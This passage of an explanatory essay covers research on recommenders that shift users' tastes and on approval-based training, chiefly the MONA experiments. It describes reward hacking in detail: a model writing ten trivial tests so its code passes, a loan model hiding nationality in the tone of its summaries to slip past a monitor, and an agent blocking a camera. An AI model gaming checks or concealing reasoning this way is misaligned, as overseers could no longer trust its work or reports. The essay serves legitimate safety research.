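The researchers also built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender was scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained this way had caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it.

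Krueger and colleagues proposed moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it can't benefit from changes it has made. This worked well in the small game but not in the news recommender, probably because the copies diverged and came to need different recommendations.

The researchers programmed the simulated users to change, so the simulation isn't evidence about real readers. It does show that a developer can get a system that exploits changes in its users by changing only the training procedure, without changing the score.

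### Forecasting a change in taste

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed predicting such changes before releasing a recommender. They represent a user's preferences and an item as lists of numbers, *u* and *x*, and the item's value to her is *u*·*x*, the sum of the products of matching entries. They assume that she chooses an item from the list on her screen with a probability proportional to e^(*β* *u*·*x*), where a larger *β* means less random choices. The method then works like this:

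1. A network studies records of what users saw and chose, and learns to estimate their next preferences. Nobody can observe those preferences, so training rewards estimates that predict the users' actual choices.
2. The new recommender picks a list, the network simulates a choice from it, and the choice joins the user's history. Repeating this gives a forecast of how her preferences would develop.
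3. The developer compares the forecast with "safe" preferences, meaning either those she started with or those she would have developed if a recommender had shown her items at random.

Random recommendations are a rough stand-in for having no recommender. To penalise unwanted changes, the researchers add to the usual score the value the chosen items would have had under each safe preference. In the two-evening example, adding the value under the viewer's original taste gives true crime 13 + 8 = 21 and gardening 12 + 12 = 24, so gardening scores higher.

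The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose tastes moved towards whatever they expected to find rewarding. For recommenders trained directly on these users, the table shows total values over each user's interactions.

| Recommender | Value under current preferences | Value under original preferences | Value under preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the next interaction | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
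| Maximises the long-term total | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises the long-term total, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender did best by its own measure, but users as they originally were would have found its choices worthless. The penalty prevented most of the change in users. It also cut engagement by 30%, to slightly below that of the short-term recommender, a loss that a company would hardly consider small.

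In practice, a developer would have to train and check the recommender on the learned model instead of real users. The penalty worked almost as well that way, with the three values adding up to 15.52 instead of 16.05. The learned model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the total for the unpenalised one, at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to reward recommenders for changing users, by making people with certain tastes choose less randomly. The penalty also succeeded partly because the researchers trained the penalised recommender on the same three values they used to judge it. The penalty applies to every departure from the safe preferences, including ones that the user would welcome.

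### What people click and what they say they want

Evidence from real platforms mostly concerns a different problem: engagement is a poor measure of what people want even if their tastes never change. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering for two minutes. For 806 users in the United States, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

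The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the answers varied within the chronological feed.

| Users' answers about the tweets | Algorithm's feed compared with the chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Want to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Want to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 SD |
| Author expresses anger, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
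| Author expresses anger, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Author is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| How the reader feels about the other political side | −0.17 SD |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it, so ranking by time spent favours a feed whose political tweets people say they like less.

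Ranking by what people say they want also has problems. Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated and picked the ten that user most wanted to see. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, but mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other side. They were less hostile towards the user's own side but about as hostile towards the user's opponents. With only about twenty tweets to choose from, we can't tell from this test whether people would have welcomed polite tweets from opponents.

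Companies may not have to choose between the two kinds of rating. In the version of their paper published in 2025, Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make users more likely to stay. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (August 2026) compared the values expressed in posts that X amplified with the values that 715 users said they held. They trace the mismatch to conflicts in what people engage with.

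### Feeds that change opinions

The Twitter audit measured reactions to single tweets, not lasting changes. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had replaced the algorithm's feed with a chronological one and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this result in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the algorithm's feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Some had used the algorithm's feed before and others had not, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching it on and off separately.

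Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several questions. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the effect was 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss effects the algorithm has already had.

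The positive results come from about 1,200 people who had opted out of X's default feed, so these users may not be typical. Neither switch significantly changed which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties.

Other rankings can change those feelings. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 social media users recruited in 2024. Four of the rankings aimed to reduce polarisation. The results showed that changing the ranking could reduce polarisation without sacrificing engagement.

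These experiments are reasonably good evidence that a feed can change people's opinions, but not that an engagement algorithm learned to change people because doing so would raise its score. X's algorithm could have made users more conservative simply by showing them posts it predicted they would click. In the version that Milli and colleagues describe, the algorithm predicted engagement with each tweet, and those predictions did not take into account what the user might enjoy next month.

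A company's decisions could still give its recommender a longer-term incentive. Platforms test versions of their algorithms and keep those that retain users, which resembles the selection step in Krueger and colleagues' experiment. These studies did not test whether it has the same effect. A direct test would give similar users two versions of a recommender, one trained on the next click and one on months of engagement, and check whether the second shifted its users' tastes towards whatever was easiest to satisfy. So far, the evidence that systems learn to do this comes from simulations designed to reward it.

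### Which self should judge?

A developer who could predict every change in a user's tastes would still have to decide which tastes count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of sequential decisions to include this choice. In the standard model, an action *a* moves the world from state *s* to state *s*′ and earns a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′). The paper adds the user's "cognitive state" *θ*, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward, now written *R*_*θ*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), depends on *θ*, and each action can change both the world and *θ*.

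The same sequence of actions now has several possible totals, depending on whose ratings the developer adds up. For the two evenings of videos, they are:

| What the system shows | Her tastes on each evening | Her tastes at the start | Her tastes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening twice | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| True crime twice | 13 | 8 | 18 |

True crime does best when the videos are judged by her tastes at the end, because this ignores how little she liked the first one. Carroll and colleagues say that judging this way leaves a system free to influence people, since a person's approval at the end outweighs any objection she had at the start. They consider ordinary RLHF similar, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Hindsight feedback also relies on what the person thinks afterwards.

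Adding up her ratings from each evening gives her earlier self some weight, but not enough to prevent the change if the system has long enough to benefit from it. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which a person can change once and can't change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. The viewer meets this condition, since 9 is more than 6.

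Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help. Clickbait pleases users at first and then disillusions them, so a system that plans only one step ahead will keep showing it, while one that plans further ahead will stop.

Judging recommendations by the viewer's original tastes protects her from being drawn into true crime, but it can also trap people in their existing views. If she starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep her one, and will steer her back if she changes her mind. Updating her recorded preferences from time to time won't necessarily help, because she may repeat the views that the system has maintained.

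This standard can even push someone away from the preferences it is meant to serve. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however miserable he becomes.

A developer could instead choose one fixed standard, such as what the person would want if she were free of certain biases. Somebody then has to set that standard, and a wrong choice could override what she wants at every stage of her life. Even a well-chosen standard can have the poet's problem, because the life that scores best by it may turn her into someone who rejects it.

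Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either encourages unwanted influence in some example or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious objective lets the system act only if every self the person could become would prefer the result to the system doing nothing. Which plans pass depends on what counts as doing nothing. If it means an empty screen worth 0, both plans for the two evenings pass, because the lower of her two selves' scores is 6 for gardening and 8 for true crime. If it means a feed of gardening videos, true crime fails, because her original self gives true crime 8 and the gardening feed 12. In many of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only option that passes.

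### When the change is the purpose

People often want to be changed. Pupils expect a teacher to alter what they believe and enjoy, and patients go to therapy to change how they think. A system that avoided all influence on people would be useless for teaching or therapy. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences and giving it an incentive to preserve them. They generally prefer the first, because they don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

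Suppose the viewer's alternative to gardening videos is piano lessons rather than true crime. She rates the first evening 4, because scales are dull, and the second 9, because she can play a tune. She now finds gardening videos boring. The ratings are the same as for true crime, but most people would approve of this change. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can come with a story in which the influence looks desirable. A rule that uses only these ratings can't allow the piano lessons while forbidding the true crime.

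The developer therefore needs other information, such as whether the user asked for the change and whether it came from practice and evidence or from repetition and flattery. Asking the piano student beforehand would settle her case, since people who sign up for lessons want to end up liking music more. Asking beforehand wouldn't be enough in the case of the man who wants help becoming a poet.

People also withdraw their consent. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse if she asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant can either refuse, overriding what she wants now, or agree, breaking the promise she asked it to keep. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction could also soothe her worries about her health until she no longer wants it to refuse.

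## Approval of each step instead of its outcome: the MONA experiments

The assistant gains by soothing Alice's worries only because its reward includes ratings she gives later. A developer could remove that gain by rewarding each action only for how good an overseer expects it to be, before its results are known. An overseer who knew what Alice had originally asked for would probably disapprove of the soothing, and Alice's later contentment would not add to the assistant's reward.

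### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano proposed systems of this kind in 2014 and called them approval-directed agents. In his essay *Approval directed agents*, copied on the explanatory website Arbital, he worries that if machines that pursue goals are as clever as people, their goals may shape the future as much as people's do. His alternative, defined in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, is an agent that picks the action its operator would consider best "upon reflection". An assistant choosing between emailing the baker's landlord and signing the lease would need to predict which action the baker would approve of, but it wouldn't need a formula for a successful bakery.

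Christiano thought that judging outcomes directly would require an overseer who could evaluate everything that follows from an action, which is far more than most tasks need. But his own definition is also hard to apply, because nobody can observe what the baker would think after ample reflection. A real system has to rely on her actual judgment or a prediction of it.

In a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler suggested that a network could learn to predict approval and disapproval from news, fiction, advice columns and law reports, which describe what people do and what others think of it. Volunteers could try to fool the network with difficult cases, which would become new training data. Drexler thought the resulting model could give an approval-directed agent sensible defaults in situations its operator had never commented on. If the model predicted that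 people would care about an action but could not predict whether they would approve, the agent could ask.

A model that predicts whether people would approve of an event may not predict the event itself. It might correctly predict that people would object to a poisoned river without predicting that a certain plan would poison one. It can therefore be used to reject a plan whose intended result is bad, but not to prevent an accident that nobody foresaw. Drexler expected the standards for approval to be fairly simple for self-driving cars and possibly intractable for tasks with broad effects on society.

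He also proposed a way to optimise advice without rewarding pressure on the client. Suppose a plan would earn the baker £10,000 if she adopted it, and a forceful presentation raises the chance that she does from 50% to 90%. If the adviser's score is the expected profit, forcefulness raises it from £5,000 to £9,000. If the score is the expected profit given that she adopts the plan, it is £10,000 either way. Like the commenter's planner that ignores the effects of its own message, this method works best when the designer can calculate the score. Scores based on records of real clients are less reliable, because wording that scared off all but the most capable bakers would raise the average profit of those who accepted. The Future of Humanity Institute report also warns that competition between developers may favour advisers whose messages are appealing rather than valuable.

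### The term that disappears

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed approval into a training method called MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval") and tested it at Google DeepMind. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system gets a high total reward from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps.

Let *r*ₜ be the reward for the action at step *t*. Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) chooses that action to maximise

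*r*ₜ + E[*γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …],

where the sum runs to the end of the task and *γ* is the discount factor. MONA chooses it to maximise

*r*ₜ + *A*ₜ,

where *A*ₜ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. She makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

In ordinary RL, later rewards influence the training of earlier actions. If an early action makes a later evaluation easier to game, training makes that action more likely, even if nobody notices the connection. With MONA, later rewards still train later actions, but not earlier ones. Because this optimisation is short-sighted, any foresight has to come from the overseer.

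Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that MONA and ordinary RL give agents different incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if a causal path runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. In ordinary RL, such paths run through every later state and reward. In MONA, they run only through the action's immediate result, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. A MONA agent therefore still has an incentive to win approval by misleading the overseer.

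### Ten identical tests

In the coding experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program. Its main reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed. Another copy of the model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem, and this grade counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program. Ordinary RL and MONA used the same rewards.

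Suppose both a varied and a trivial set of tests get full marks from the grader, and the program passes 80% of the varied tests and all the trivial ones. Without discounting, the two methods would value the test-writing step like this:

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Value under ordinary RL | Value under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

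After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary RL typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting also raised its reward by 0.016, because each character in the program carried a penalty of 0.002. The model trained with MONA sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary RL earned higher measured rewards, but MONA's programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

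Both methods graded every step, so the comparison shows that grading steps is not enough to prevent the trick if training then adds up the grades.

However, nothing in the table would make MONA favour varied tests either. The model trained with MONA presumably kept writing them because the starting model did. The grader may have slightly favoured easy tests, since a model is more likely to make a mistake in a hard one. The researchers had also told the model to act as a "bad programmer", because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. They believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

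### A verdict hidden in the tone

The loan experiment used invented applications for $5,000. The model summarised each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers set the answers so that accepting every Welsh applicant and rejecting every English one was always correct, while comparing income with expenses gave the correct answer only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4.

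Ordinary RL exceeded this limit even though the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to base its decision on that tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's reward fell sharply. MONA scored roughly 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference.

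The researchers think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide its reasoning. When they once reversed the monitor's reward by accident, so that the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, it still conveyed nationality only through tone. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding the decision can change the summary, but weak evidence that monitoring causes concealment.

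### A box in front of the camera

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, uses a 4 × 4 grid and no language model. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the designers expect the agent to score once. The agent can instead block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. If the intended route takes 6 moves and the trick takes 20, the agent earns 0.94 for the intended route and 1.80 for the trick.

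*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from data DeepMind released. Agents trained with ordinary RL used the trick 91.5% of the time and showed the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With MONA, agents used the trick 0% of the time and showed the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also applied MONA to an agent that always used the trick, and the agent learned to push in a single box instead. MONA can therefore remove a trick an agent already uses, as well as stop it from learning one.

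The approval in these runs was close to ideal. The researchers had calculated the best intended strategy and approved each move according to how well that strategy would do afterwards. When they added random errors to the approval in a simpler version of the agent, the intended behaviour became less consistent. Letting the agent plan several moves ahead could compensate for this, and at some planning horizons the agent did well without blocking the camera. But agents blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew.

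The researchers deliberately made a multi-step trick available in all three settings, so the results don't show how often ordinary RL would find one elsewhere. In another of their experiments, ordinary RL didn't teach the trick they expected. Two language models bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected them to learn to take turns winning at very low prices. The models tried this but went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA.

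### Where the approval comes from

MONA loses its protection if approval depends on results. To show this, Farquhar and colleagues gave each loan summary to a separate model that stayed fixed during training, and used the reward for that model's decision as approval for the summary. The model in training received no reward for the summary from its own later decision, but it still learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone because the fixed model also responded to tone.

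They list six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer imagines finishing the task herself and approves actions that would help her do it.
2. She predicts how useful the action will be if the system carries on, without seeing what it does next.
3. She asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen.
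4. She finishes the task herself, in a simulation or in reality, and bases approval on the reward she gets.
5. The system finishes the task in a simulation, and she bases approval on the consequences.
6. The system finishes the task in reality, and its later rewards become the approval, which is ordinary RL again.

Farquhar and colleagues expect that having the overseer predict an action's usefulness will often be the right choice. Even a prediction market can lead the overseer to reward a trick without knowing it exists. If traders bet on the rewards for loan decisions, they might notice the negative tone and correctly predict a high reward, with no reason to tell anyone about the trick.

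### Seeing further than the overseer

Because MONA relies on the overseer's forecasts, it can miss good strategies that she doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve it in advance would probably have marked it down. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a surprising move that wins is a good move, whereas a surprising business plan that gets a high score may be good or may have scored well because of a fault in the score.

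A system trained with MONA can still do better than its overseer. Suppose a chess player judges positions well but has time to consider only three of the 30 legal moves. The system can try all 30 and choose the one that leads to the position she would value most, which she might have missed. But training doesn't reward it for choosing a position whose strength she can't see. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after each action, MONA does at least as well as the expert. The proof assumes that approval is accurate, and an overseer who consistently overrates bold moves would teach the system to make them.

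Under MONA, a system can still get a higher reward by misleading the overseer within a single step. The baker's report on a second shop is one step, so MONA does not stop a system from making it persuasive instead of correct. In the coding experiment, the model could also have written a program that recognised its ten tests and returned the expected answers. An overseer could ask for an explanation before she approves each action, but the researchers acknowledge that this can make single-step hacking more likely.

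The MONA paper recommends choosing the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately. A smaller step is easier to inspect, but more of its value depends on what comes later, so judging it requires more foresight. For example, an overseer may easily see that an email to a landlord is honest but be unable to tell whether it is a sensible start to the negotiations.

Short-sighted training also doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. An agent can take the first step of a trick by accident if that step alone earns a high reward. It can also pursue goals that this stage of training never rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2020 critique by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who questioned the value of such training because a system may learn to optimise for something on its own. For example, a language model might keep a "character" its developers gave it and act on it over many steps.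 MONA removes one reason for multi-step hacking, but a developer would still have to check for others.

### Foresight or hindsight

Approval and hindsight feedback fail in different cases. If the shopper is the overseer, MONA rewards the false "yes" about the television, a mistake that hindsight feedback corrects. Hindsight feedback rewards Alice's assistant for being soothing, but an overseer can disapprove of this before it has any effect.

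An overseer other than the shopper, given the list of product features, could reject the false "yes" without waiting for a purchase. But many tasks have no such list. The experts who reviewed research ideas before anyone had tested them overrated the language model's proposals, and training on their approval would have rewarded those proposals. Hindsight is better when outcomes are easy to check and hard for the system to manipulate, as with the television. If the system can influence the later rating and a competent overseer can recognise a bad step in advance, approval is better.

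Farquhar and colleagues discuss Liang and colleagues' hindsight method, which is meant to address sycophancy. They describe sycophancy as a single-step problem, and point to their own loan experiment with the fixed model as an example of what can go wrong when feedback depends on outcomes. For systems far more capable than people, they think it would be safer to reward foresight and improve the overseer's judgment by other means, possibly debate.

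An overseer could also study past results to improve her forecasts, but this may bring back the incentive that MONA removes. If she reviews a year of loan records and finds that negative summaries usually preceded "correct" rejections, she may start to approve of negative summaries for English applicants without knowing why they work. The results would then affect the reward, though more slowly. She could more safely learn from the results of other people's work, since the system in training couldn't have influenced them.

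### Learned approval and practical use

People can't approve every step of a long training run, so a developer would probably use a learned model of approval, much as Drexler suggested. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox with two simple classifiers, one predicting the probability of the intended behaviour and the other the probability of the trick. The approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never used the trick, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval.

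An agent that usually fails at a task has little opportunity to cheat at it, so the absence of the trick is weak evidence of safety. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations had only one run. The classifiers also had to learn to recognise the trick, whereas MONA's main advantage is that nobody needs to recognise the trick. With more training, the agent might learn to do the task properly or to exploit the classifiers' mistakes.

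Standard RLHF is already short-sighted in MONA's sense when each answer is rated separately and later ratings don't affect how the model is trained on it. This doesn't prevent sycophancy, which can occur within a single answer. Short-sighted training matters more for agents that carry out long tasks, because an early action can affect how people or programs judge later ones.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the AI systems of the time, because they thought those systems were too weak and too limited in their uses to justify the likely loss of performance. They recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust a monitor to find them all.

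Even then, a developer may find the benefit hard to demonstrate. In the coding experiment, the better programs had lower measured reward, and the researchers could identify them as better only because they had a separate set of good tests. A developer without such tests would see only that MONA had lowered the score.
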